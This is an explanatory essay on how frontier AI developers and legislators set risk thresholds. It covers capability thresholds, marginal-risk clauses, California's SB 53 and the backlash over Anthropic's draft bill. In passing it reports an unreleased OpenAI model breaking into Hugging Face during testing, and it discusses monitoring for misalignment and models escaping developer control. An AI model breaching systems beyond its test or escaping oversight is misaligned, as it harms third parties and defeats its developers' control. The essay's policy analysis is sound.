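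Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, as exploratory and only for illustration. For that reason, the company wrote, "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria".

### What changed in 2026

SaferAI scored documents from 2025, and the two highest-scoring companies have since changed their policies considerably. Stelling and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic later revised its capability thresholds for AI systems that automate AI research and for those that help develop new biological and chemical weapons.

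Anthropic now also publishes long risk reports. In its August 2026 report, it argues that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". Heron's developer put a number on the same sort of quantity, 0.15 deaths a year, but Anthropic describes it only in words. Anthropic also addresses the possibility that it has failed to notice misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general. It considers severe misalignment of this kind very unlikely, and thinks that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

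Readers could interpret those words very differently. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%. The chance that such misalignment exists and that nobody prevents the harm would then be

1/20 × 40% = 2%

Another reader might take the same words to mean 1 in 1,000 and 75%, which gives 0.025%, or one eightieth as much. Both readings are fairly natural. Coverage of the report's ratings also differs. Axios said the rise from "very low" to "low" concerned misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, while SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes it to a category of smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems.

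In its 2026 framework, unlike in the previous one, OpenAI says that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over AI. It also writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. However, the section on accepting risk sets no maximum probability. OpenAI compares a model with tiers of ability, adds a safety margin, and makes what it calls a holistic judgment.

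The older framework, from 2025, remained in force. It required OpenAI to halt development of any model with "Critical" abilities, the most serious category, until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra because it might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the framework, partly because another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

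OpenAI announced new monitoring that checks everything its most capable models produce in training and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. According to Constantin, this adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI published that figure, but Constantin reports no estimate of the harm the monitoring should prevent. If the computing for a training run costs $500 million, monitoring would add $100 million. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, that would be worth paying to avoid about seven expected deaths. OpenAI may well have had good reasons to pay for the monitoring without such a calculation, since the model that broke out could also have damaged the company.

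On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The capability threshold made OpenAI stop and require stronger safeguards, and nobody needed to estimate deaths for it to work.

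Later that month OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that companies in nuclear power and other hazardous industries prepare. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star". In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company sandboxes models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release.

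A safety case is normally an argument that a system's risk is acceptable, so its writers and reviewers need some idea of what level of risk is acceptable. In the nuclear industry, engineers can compare their estimates with a regulator's published limit. Without such a limit, an AI safety case can still expose weak reasoning and missing evidence, but two reviewers who agree on all the facts could disagree about whether to release the system.

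### Comparing risk with competitors

Several frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company take account of what its competitors have already released. OpenAI's clause lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The adjustment also must not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm.

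A clause in OpenAI's safety framework lets the company reduce its safeguards under certain conditions, but not drop them. Fortune (2025) described the change more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk".

The conditions still leave a lot of room. Go back to Heron, and recall that 20 groups a year try to use it for an attack, one in 100 gets past the safeguards, and each that does has a 1-in-2,000 chance of success. Suppose a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop only 90 groups in 100. Heron's developer could relax its own safeguards until they stopped 91 in 100, and they would still be more protective than the rival's. The annual chance of an attack with Heron's help would become

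20 × 9/100 × 1/2,000 = 9/10,000

which is nine times what it was. Whether this breaks OpenAI's condition about overall risk depends on what the attackers would otherwise have done. If they would simply have used the rival's model, the world is hardly any more dangerous than before.

This is a sensible argument for the clause. Strict safeguards on Heron save nobody if every attacker can get the same help elsewhere, and they may inconvenience honest users, such as vaccine researchers. But a developer that reasons this way only has to compare its contribution with everyone else's, and never has to say what total would be too high.

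Stelling and colleagues found similar reasoning at other companies. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same abilities without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Meta's commitment to stop development applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, so it would not cover a second model with the same dangerous ability.

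OpenAI uses a stricter baseline elsewhere in the same framework. To decide whether a model gives novices dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before the present generation of AI. This baseline stays fixed when competitors release better models, although OpenAI may use competitors' current models as the baseline when it decides how much protection its own model needs.

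A developer that considers only marginal risk can still state a number. Heron's developer, for example, could promise to add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the annual probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues favour roughly this kind of limit for existing dangers. They warn against including models that competitors have not yet released in the baseline, because each company could then behave recklessly on the assumption that the others will.

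### The reasons developers give

The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the leading developers, accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, and thinks they could become a better basis for decisions if estimates improve. For now it favours capability thresholds as a compromise, because they are a better guide to danger than the amount of computing used to train a model and are easier to measure than risk.

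Developers and regulators discussed the same problem at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Britain's AI Security Institute brought together people from Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's summary, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, participants, like the Forum, pointed out that frontier AI is new and has little data on past incidents. They also said that the risk of frontier systems is hard to estimate because people can use them for almost anything.

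Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. British history only partly supports this, because by the time HSE published its limits, nuclear stations had been running in Britain for about 30 years and engineers had records of how pumps and other components failed. But HSE needed those records mainly to check whether plants met its limits, not to choose them.

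Koessler and colleagues take the point about general-purpose technology seriously, but don't think it rules out risk thresholds. Courts already decide which of a product's many effects its maker should be held responsible for. A regulator could begin with cases where a single event causes large-scale harm and no other company has built a product on top of the model. This would cover Heron's attack and exclude most of the remote consequences that make the task look impossible.

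OpenAI gave another reason in September 2026, when it explained why safety cases for AI might not match those for aviation or nuclear power. It said each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity", which roughly means that a more capable model may behave in ways its developers could not have predicted from earlier models. If so, even a good record of past incidents would be of limited use. Waymo has a milder version of this problem when it combines crash data from different versions of its software.

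### The case for setting limits anyway

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to set risk thresholds even while estimates of risk are poor. A limit on deaths refers directly to the harm people care about, so a company is less likely to put effort into guarding against an AI ability that turns out to be harmless. Companies can also measure the harm from biological attacks and cyberattacks in the same unit, which makes it easier to direct safety spending to where it does the most good. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide, once a product is finished, that its estimated risk is acceptable after all.

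A limit of this kind would also let companies choose their own safeguards, so regulators would not have to prescribe measures that might be out of date within a year. But regulators would have to check the companies' estimates, which takes far more expertise than checking whether a company has installed a particular safeguard.

The strongest objection after poor data is that companies would produce estimates just below the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different steps. For a biological attack, one could estimate how much a model helps with the idea, and others how much it helps to acquire, multiply, prepare and release the agent. Suppose each finds that the model raises the chance of success at their step by a fifth. The chance of completing all five steps would rise by a factor of

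1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.5

No single expert would easily see that the combined answer was so large, or know which answer would bring the total under the limit. The method still depends on someone choosing the right steps and on attackers being unable to skip any of them.

Someone also has to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly copy other industries or look at risks that people already accept, while few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators are an exception. They used airline revenue per death to estimate aviation's benefit for each death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. If airlines earned $5 billion for every death (an invented figure), a type of shipping that earned $10 billion could be allowed two deaths. An AI developer that published such a ratio would be openly stating a taboo trade-off. Koessler and colleagues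 instead object that revenue would leave out many of AI's benefits, such as scientific discoveries.

Given these difficulties, they recommend that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions but not determine them. A company could use its limit to help set capability thresholds. It could also require that a risk estimate above the limit trigger further tests, or a report to its board or a regulator who might be able to veto the release. This seems a reasonable compromise because it limits the damage from an estimate that is too high or too low. But a company could ignore a limit that only informs its decisions, so the limit's effect would depend largely on whether outsiders could see both the limit and the estimate.

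Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the limits, but they want companies to start experimenting now. Companies and governments also have a practical reason to cooperate, because neither can estimate the risk well alone. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might attempt an attack and how vulnerable society is. At present, governments ask companies to define what is intolerable, and companies answer that the question needs a wider discussion.

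### Which reasons explain the silence

Neither the Frontier Model Forum's paper nor the OECD's summary mentions lawsuits, moral outrage or bad publicity as a reason for avoiding a figure. Outsiders infer those motives, largely from other industries. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and consider this part of the purpose of such commitments. The risk of liability is a plausible incentive to leave out a number, but it doesn't show that any company did so for that reason.

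The frameworks of OpenAI and xAI give numbers of deaths, with a sum of money beside them. If the taboo on trading lives were the main obstacle to stating an acceptable risk, one might expect the companies to state how much risk of financial loss they accept, since a limit such as a 1% annual chance of causing $1 billion in damage would offend hardly anyone. Stelling and colleagues found no limit of that kind either. The taboo may still matter, but it doesn't explain why companies state no limit on the risk of financial loss.

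None of the twelve companies published a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attempts to trick a model may succeed. Scarce data doesn't explain this omission, because a company can measure that rate through repeated tests in its own laboratory, without waiting for a catastrophe. OpenAI says it identifies an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so it may have such numbers internally. It could have other reasons to keep them private, for instance because a success rate depends heavily on how hard the testers try, or because the figure might help attackers.

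Fear of punitive damages from American juries has a similar weakness as an explanation. Naver, which is South Korean, and G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates, presumably worry less about such damages than OpenAI does. Yet both scored below 10% on defining a risk tolerance, while the three companies that scored higher are all American. This is only weak evidence against liability being the main reason, because Naver and G42 may have modelled their frameworks on those of the American companies.

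A simpler explanation for all these omissions may be that companies want to remain free to release their products. Any precise limit can force a company to delay a model it wants to sell. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber abilities, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues describe this sequence and note that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has weakened a commitment or corrected a badly designed one. The timing is suspicious, but xAI may have concluded that the tests were a poor guide to danger.

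There is also evidence that developers are sincere when they say risk is hard to estimate. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was running without the new monitoring. Constantin reports that the chief scientist's explanation was that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company that misjudges its model's abilities this badly has good reason to distrust its estimate of how many people the model might kill.

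Better evidence could come from documents that the public can't see. Companies that sign the European code send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and OpenAI describes its public document as a summary of the one it maintains for that purpose. If the confidential versions contain maximum probabilities that the public ones leave out, fear of publicity or lawsuits would explain the omission much better than poor data would. If they contain none, the developers' stated reasons would be more believable, although a company that fears lawsuits might avoid writing a number down anywhere.

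A change in the law would provide another test of whether liability explains the companies' silence. Suppose a legislature gave AI developers something like Viscusi's safe harbour, so that plaintiffs could not use a reasonable risk threshold against them in court. If several companies then published one, liability was probably why they hadn't done so before. If they still published nothing, while continuing to release figures on their models' abilities and the cost of monitoring those models, it would be hard to keep attributing their silence to liability.

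## The 50-casualty figure in AI law and the outcry of October 2026

AI developers have avoided stating how much risk of death they accept, but legislators have put a casualty figure into law. California's SB 53 treats an AI risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. In October 2026 the same figure appeared in a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, and critics accused the company of asking for permission to kill 50 people. The figure was a severity cutoff, not a limit on risk, but the episode is the best evidence so far of how people react when an AI company publicly uses a number of deaths.

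### What the cutoff does in SB 53

ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the act, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. The first is death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the second is more than $1 billion in damage to property. Either must come from a single incident. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its September analysis of the bill, lists the three kinds of incident that count:

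- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human supervision, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would qualify. The committee's synopsis shortens this to "more than 50 deaths", and some headline writers later did the same.

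A risk above the cutoff mainly triggers documentation and reporting requirements. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it identifies abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does about them. It must summarise its assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make misleading statements about any of this. None of these duties stops a company from releasing a model that it considers catastrophically dangerous.

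SB 53 uses the 50-person cutoff to define which risks a developer must plan for and write about, but developers must also report some smaller harms. If a developer loses control of a model and even one person is hurt as a result, it has 15 days to report the incident. If it discovers that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, even to one person, it has 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act, now law, imposes similar duties. As proposed in 2025, it set a narrower test than California's because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Anthropic's June 2026 summary of proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes both states as already requiring developers to test their models, publish a safety framework and report the results. The cutoffs in these laws therefore work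 by requiring companies to disclose information.

### From 100 people to 50

In July 2025 the cutoff in SB 53 was still more than 100 people, according to an earlier analysis by the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). By 5 September the bill's author had reduced it to 50. The committee's September synopsis lists the main changes made to satisfy opponents, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't include the reduction to 50, which makes sense because a lower cutoff brings more risks under the law.

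Another change, however, narrowed the definition. The July version counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the September version counts only harm from a single incident. Suppose a group uses an AI model to plan six attacks in different cities, each of which kills 20 people. The July version could have treated these as one scheme with 120 deaths. Under the September version, none of the attacks reaches the cutoff, even though the cutoff is half what it was in July.

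The two committee analyses don't derive either number from an estimate of risk. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's bill, describes such cutoffs as a compromise between people worried about AI, who push for a lower number, and industry, which pushes for a higher one. That is probably the best available explanation. By contrast, HSE, the British safety regulator, paired its figure of 50 deaths with a frequency and based the limit on an actual industrial site.

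The July version would also have required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The developer would have had to admit that it was accepting a danger to more than 100 people, though it would not have had to give a probability. The September analysis lists no such requirement.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but by June 2026 it thought that requiring companies to disclose their risks was no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the US government block or deter the release of models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". It also called for independent evaluators to review developers' risk reports and for fines that increase with a company's worldwide revenue. It argued that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as these proposals. The proposal's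 summary does not include a casualty figure.

Some congressional offices asked what this would look like as a bill, and Anthropic wrote one. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes its definition of catastrophic risk, which follows SB 53 almost word for word but uses the casualty cutoff for a different purpose.

| Text | Cutoff | What a risk above the cutoff leads to |
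|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 people or $1 billion | The developer publishes its plans and assessments, and its reasons for any release that poses such a risk |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | The developer publishes its plans and assessments |
| Anthropic's summary, June 2026 | None stated | The government may block the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | The government may ask a court to block the model, if further conditions are met |

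The risk must be imminent as well as foreseeable, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. Federal officials would have to establish that only a blocking order could prevent the catastrophe. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

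Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would check each developer's models. The developer could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it, which is rather long given the urgency.

### Ten days in October

Politico reported on the confidential draft on Friday 16 October, citing three people who knew of Anthropic's efforts to interest members of Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) summarized the report that evening, including that the government could block a model "only if" it posed a risk above the cutoff. An Anthropic spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot.

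On Saturday Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, published a long criticism of the draft. Other safety advocates also criticized it over the weekend. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the bill made him "viscerally angry".

By Monday the general press had the story. The headline on Wilkins's (2026) article accused Anthropic of "secretly lobbying" for a rule that would let the government shut down a model only when it was about to kill more than 50 people. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, had already replied to the critics on X. On Tuesday Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as "on the defensive", and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics said the draft would let technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts and monetise human life".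 The same day Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of the text.

The criticism continued on 25 October, when the technology journalist Brian Merchant called the bill "a bad joke" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026). Truthdig's headline about "50 free kills" was part of the same wave of coverage.

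These critics complained that Anthropic had set a quota of permitted deaths and, separately, that the bill would leave the government unable to stop a dangerous model in time.

### The figure as a quota

The draft describes a risk that would justify one emergency measure, which the government can use before anyone dies. It doesn't permit anyone to kill. Cimino pointed out that the cutoff "does not absolve companies of liability" and that the draft leaves state common law on liability in place. If a model contributed to 30 deaths, the families could still sue. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, criticized letting a company write its own rules, but also observed that a threshold for blocking a release "is not a declaration that smaller harms are acceptable".

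Still, the people who talked about a quota had noticed a real gap in the draft. Below the cutoff, the Commerce Department could not get a blocking order, and the draft would forbid every other federal agency to suspend a model. If officials learned that a model was about to cause an accident that would kill 40 people, they could not order its suspension. The company might pay heavily afterwards, so "free" is the wrong word, but the federal government would have to rely on other measures or on the company's cooperation to prevent the accident.

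Because the cutoff applies to a single incident, it also excludes deaths that happen one at a time. The families who have sued Character Technologies and OpenAI over suicides allege this kind of harm. A chatbot that contributed to 1,000 separate suicides a year would never reach the cutoff, although it would cause far more expected deaths than Heron, the invented AI model. Anthropic's draft leaves child-safety laws in place, so states could still act against some of these dangers.

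The complaint about putting a price on life is weaker, because the draft's two thresholds, 50 people and $1 billion, are alternatives. Nothing in the definition lets a company offset deaths with money, and a model that threatened 51 people would meet the cutoff even if it threatened no property. Anyone can still divide one figure by the other to get $20 million per casualty, and under Tetlock's theory of taboo trade-offs, seeing lives and dollars in the same sentence may be enough to anger people.

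### Too little power to act

The safety advocates objected mainly to the conditions attached to the figure. Mowshowitz called the requirements for a blocking order an "absurdly high bar", as Novara Media reported, and thought the bill would leave people less safe than if Congress did nothing.

The effect of combining a cutoff with an imminence test is easiest to see with some invented dangers.

| Danger | Expected deaths | Above the cutoff? | Imminent? |
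|---|---|---|---|
| A certain accident tomorrow that kills 40 people | 40 | No | Yes |
| A 90% chance this week of an attack that kills 60 | 54 | Yes | Yes |
| A 1% chance over the next three years of an attack that kills 100,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Probably not |

The government could probably get an order only in the second case, although the third danger is nearly 20 times as large in expected deaths. Heron's possible attack would fall far short of the imminence test, even though the risk exceeds its own developer's threshold. A judge might read "imminent" more loosely, and Neely expected the bill's effect to depend partly on the meaning of that word.

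Imminence is an awkward test for AI because a government has its best chance to act before a model is released. At that point there may be no known attacker and no date for an attack. By the time someone is close to finishing a biological weapon, blocking the model that helped them may achieve nothing.

The draft also makes the court hearing difficult for the government. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a provision requiring the court to decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The drafting is lopsided, though a judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for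 the hearing.

The government might also struggle to gather evidence. Evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expected them to compete to offer developers the "least bothersome audits", and Mowshowitz thought an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. In July 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set standards for evaluators and require them to have licences.

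Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to Hashim, Anthropic's bill was also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought it would probably make blocking a model harder than under existing law. Read literally, the draft might even give a state court more freedom to act against a model that endangered 20 people than against one that endangered 2,000.

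Cimino gave respectable reasons for restricting the power to block models, arguing that it was substantial and open to abuse. Cimino also compared the proposed procedure with the way American courts can act quickly on workplace dangers. Mowshowitz also took the danger of abuse seriously, and complained that the government had already acted against Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies. But he thought the workplace comparison failed because the worst mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He added that even under workplace law, officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted a formal procedure in which the government takes a model offline first and the company can then quickly challenge the decision in court.

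The text supports this second objection much better than the first, but most of the difficulty comes from the imminence test and the court procedure, and comparatively little from the number 50. The catastrophes that worry safety advocates most would kill thousands or millions, so lowering the cutoff to 10 would hardly change whether they are covered. It would matter more for smaller incidents that serve as warnings. The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, for example, killed nobody, so it could have met the draft's cutoff only if it had threatened much worse harm than it caused. Mowshowitz cited that incident as one reason the politics of thresholds had changed, though he thought the complaints about high cutoffs had been equally valid before.

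### Anthropic's reply

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Cimino's reply. On the 50-person figure, Cimino wrote that Anthropic had "pulled directly from existing standards in California law" and that the government would keep its other tools for protecting the public. He added that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible, but he didn't suggest a new figure.

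His account of where the number came from is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because Anthropic took a definition that California uses to decide what companies must write about and used it to decide when the government may intervene. The draft's list of causes also seems shorter than California's. As Politico described it, the draft includes biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones.

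Cimino's firmest promise was to revise the wording on state laws. Anthropic wanted to make clearer that states would keep an important role, for instance in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He conceded that the bar for blocking orders should not be so high that nobody ever issues one, but he promised only to continue the discussion.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a fuller explanation in a post on X in early December, translated in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). He wrote that the draft was a quick attempt to turn the June proposals into legal language, and that he hadn't read it. He accepted responsibility for the mistakes of making the text look like a complete bill and overriding state laws too broadly.

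Amodei presented the draft as faithful to Anthropic's public position, but this is only partly true of the blocking power. The June summary did call for safeguards against misuse of the power and allowed for a lighter approach at first. However, it referred to a "significant risk" of catastrophe, which need not be imminent.

He also defended making the government go through the courts. He argued that an agency that must justify each decision to a judge tends to be stricter in practice than one with unlimited power to block models, which may become lax because nobody forces it to be rigorous. This is a reasonable argument for involving judges, but it doesn't explain why the danger must be imminent, since a judge could just as well review evidence about a danger two years away.

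Anthropic's newer proposals go further than the draft. In a late-November essay, Amodei called for internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, and evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's. He also wanted waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and a power to block models on safety grounds. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" for these ideas outside Anthropic.

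It is unclear whether any of this will change the 50-person cutoff. Amodei doesn't mention the cutoff in his December post. He also wrote that he wasn't sure Anthropic would draft new legislative language at all, because a looser set of ideas that members of Congress could use in their own bills might work better. The promised rewrite may therefore never appear as a text to compare with the first one.

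### Why SB 53 caused less anger

Critics of SB 53 in 2025 mostly objected to things other than the 50-casualty figure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the act had no systematic way to check whether companies were complying, and quoted Governor Gavin Newsom's admission that it "does a little, not enough". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* described the 50-person definition neutrally when the bill passed. Encode, whose general counsel, Calvin, was angry about Anthropic's draft, had co-sponsored SB 53 under the name Encode Justice, so he evidently had no fundamental objection to a law containing the number 50.

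The main reason is probably that the number serves a different purpose in each text. Under SB 53, a company that crosses the threshold has to explain itself, and the threshold doesn't limit anyone's power to protect the public. Under Anthropic's draft, the government may act "only if" a model threatens more than 50 people, so readers can easily conclude that 50 deaths are allowed.

Who wrote the number and how people learned about it also matter. California's legislature debated SB 53 in public hearings, where supporters and opponents could argue about the wording. Anthropic, which would have had to obey the resulting law, wrote its draft privately, and the public learned of it through a leak. Unlike HSE, Anthropic had no recommendation from a public inquiry to cite.

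The timing was also worse. Hashim noted that by October 2026 a summer of incidents with AI models and warnings from companies' employees had changed the politics, so a bill that might have seemed ambitious a year earlier looked timid. One case isn't enough to tell how much each of these differences contributed. But a taboo on putting lives next to money can't explain the contrast by itself, because SB 53 also has the same two figures in one sentence.

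Neither text states an acceptable probability of disaster. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a 1-in-10 chance or a 1-in-10,000 chance, and "imminent" refers more to when a disaster might happen than to how likely it is. So nobody could have calculated from the draft how many expected deaths Anthropic considered acceptable, and the company had not published such a figure. Critics still accused it of setting a quota, although the 50-casualty figure was already in California law.

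The critics who had studied the draft most closely wanted a lower cutoff and a government that could act earlier. A limit such as Heron's, which applies to attacks that may be years away, would have given them some of what they wanted. A developer considering publishing a risk threshold could still easily conclude from the outcry that it is dangerous to publish any number of deaths.

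## Whether thresholds set by judgment contain a hidden number

A developer can publish capability thresholds without giving any figure for deaths. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that companies that define such a threshold are still "picking an implicit quantitative risk tolerance", whether they realize it or not.

SaferAI describes a conversation its staff encountered repeatedly. One person thinks the safeguards required at a given level of AI ability are too weak, because an attack that kills over a million people is quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5%. When the first person asks whether 5% is acceptable, the other says yes, because the risk would be hard to reduce much further and inaction is at least as dangerous.

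More tests of the model might change someone's 5% estimate, but they couldn't settle whether a 5% chance is acceptable. A 5% chance of a million deaths is 50,000 expected deaths, a figure neither person had to face while they were discussing only capability thresholds. Neither says what period the 5% covers.

### How a rule can imply a risk

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which also comes largely from SaferAI, states the argument more precisely. Any two of a model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards and the risk the developer tolerates determine the third. Suppose Heron's developer publishes no risk figure, only a rule that a model with Heron's abilities must have safeguards that stop 99 out of 100 groups of attackers. If 20 groups try each year, as the developer assumed, the rule permits the same 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack.

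But that figure also depends on how many groups try. If 200 groups try, the same rule permits a chance of 1 in 1,000. A developer that has never estimated the number of groups still permits some risk, without anyone at the company having chosen how much.

SaferAI suspects that some developers make such estimates privately and don't publicize them because "numbers seem unserious". That is a guess, but it is much harder to deny that a rule permits some level of risk, even if nobody has calculated it.

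The law professor Guido Calabresi used to make a similar point to his students. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) quotes his story of a deity who offers society any gift that doesn't save lives, in exchange for the horrible deaths of 1,000 young people each year. Almost all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which was killing about 55,000 people a year. No legislature had voted for 55,000 deaths, but people knew roughly how many were dying and kept driving.

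### What one refusal reveals

Economists estimate the value of a life from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, and one could try the same with a company's safety decisions. Releasing a second invented AI model, Kestrel, adds between 0.001% and 0.1% a year to the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The developer declines a further safeguard that would halve this added risk for $200 million a year.

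| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of the attack each year | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.1 | 10 |
| Expected deaths the safeguard would avoid | 0.05 | 5 |
| Cost per expected death avoided | $4 billion | $40 million |

If the developer believes the low estimate, it has valued an expected death avoided at less than $4 billion. If it believes the high one, it has valued it at less than $40 million. Neither is damning, because at the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life, a cost-benefit analysis would reject the safeguard too. The refusal would conflict with the official value only if Kestrel's added risk were above

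$200 million / ($14.2 million × 10,000 × 1/2) ≈ 0.28% a year

Refusing to buy a safeguard sets only a maximum on the value the developer places on avoiding a death, so it is consistent with valuing lives at nothing. A safeguard that the developer did buy would set a minimum. Suppose it had earlier spent $20 million a year to halve Kestrel's risk to its present level. It was then willing to pay at least $200 million per expected death avoided on the low estimate, or $2 million on the high one. Together, the two decisions put its value between $200 million and $4 billion if it believed the low estimate, or between $2 million and $40 million if it believed the high one.

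A developer that can't decide between the estimates should average them, weighting each by how likely it thinks it is, rather than choose the one it prefers. If it thinks they are equally likely, Kestrel's expected deaths are 5.05 a year and the ceiling is about $79 million. If it thinks the low estimate is nine times as likely, expected deaths are 1.09 a year, nearly all of them from the high estimate, and the ceiling is about $367 million.

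The calculation also leaves out other reasons the developer may have had for refusing, such as doubt that the safeguard works, fear that it would shut out vaccine researchers, or a better use for the $200 million. Even without such reasons, the refusal reveals only a bound on what the developer would pay, and only to someone who knows what it believed about the risk. So although SaferAI is right that a capability threshold commits a company to tolerating some level of harm, outsiders can't infer that level from the threshold, and the company may not know it either.

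### Reasons to state the number

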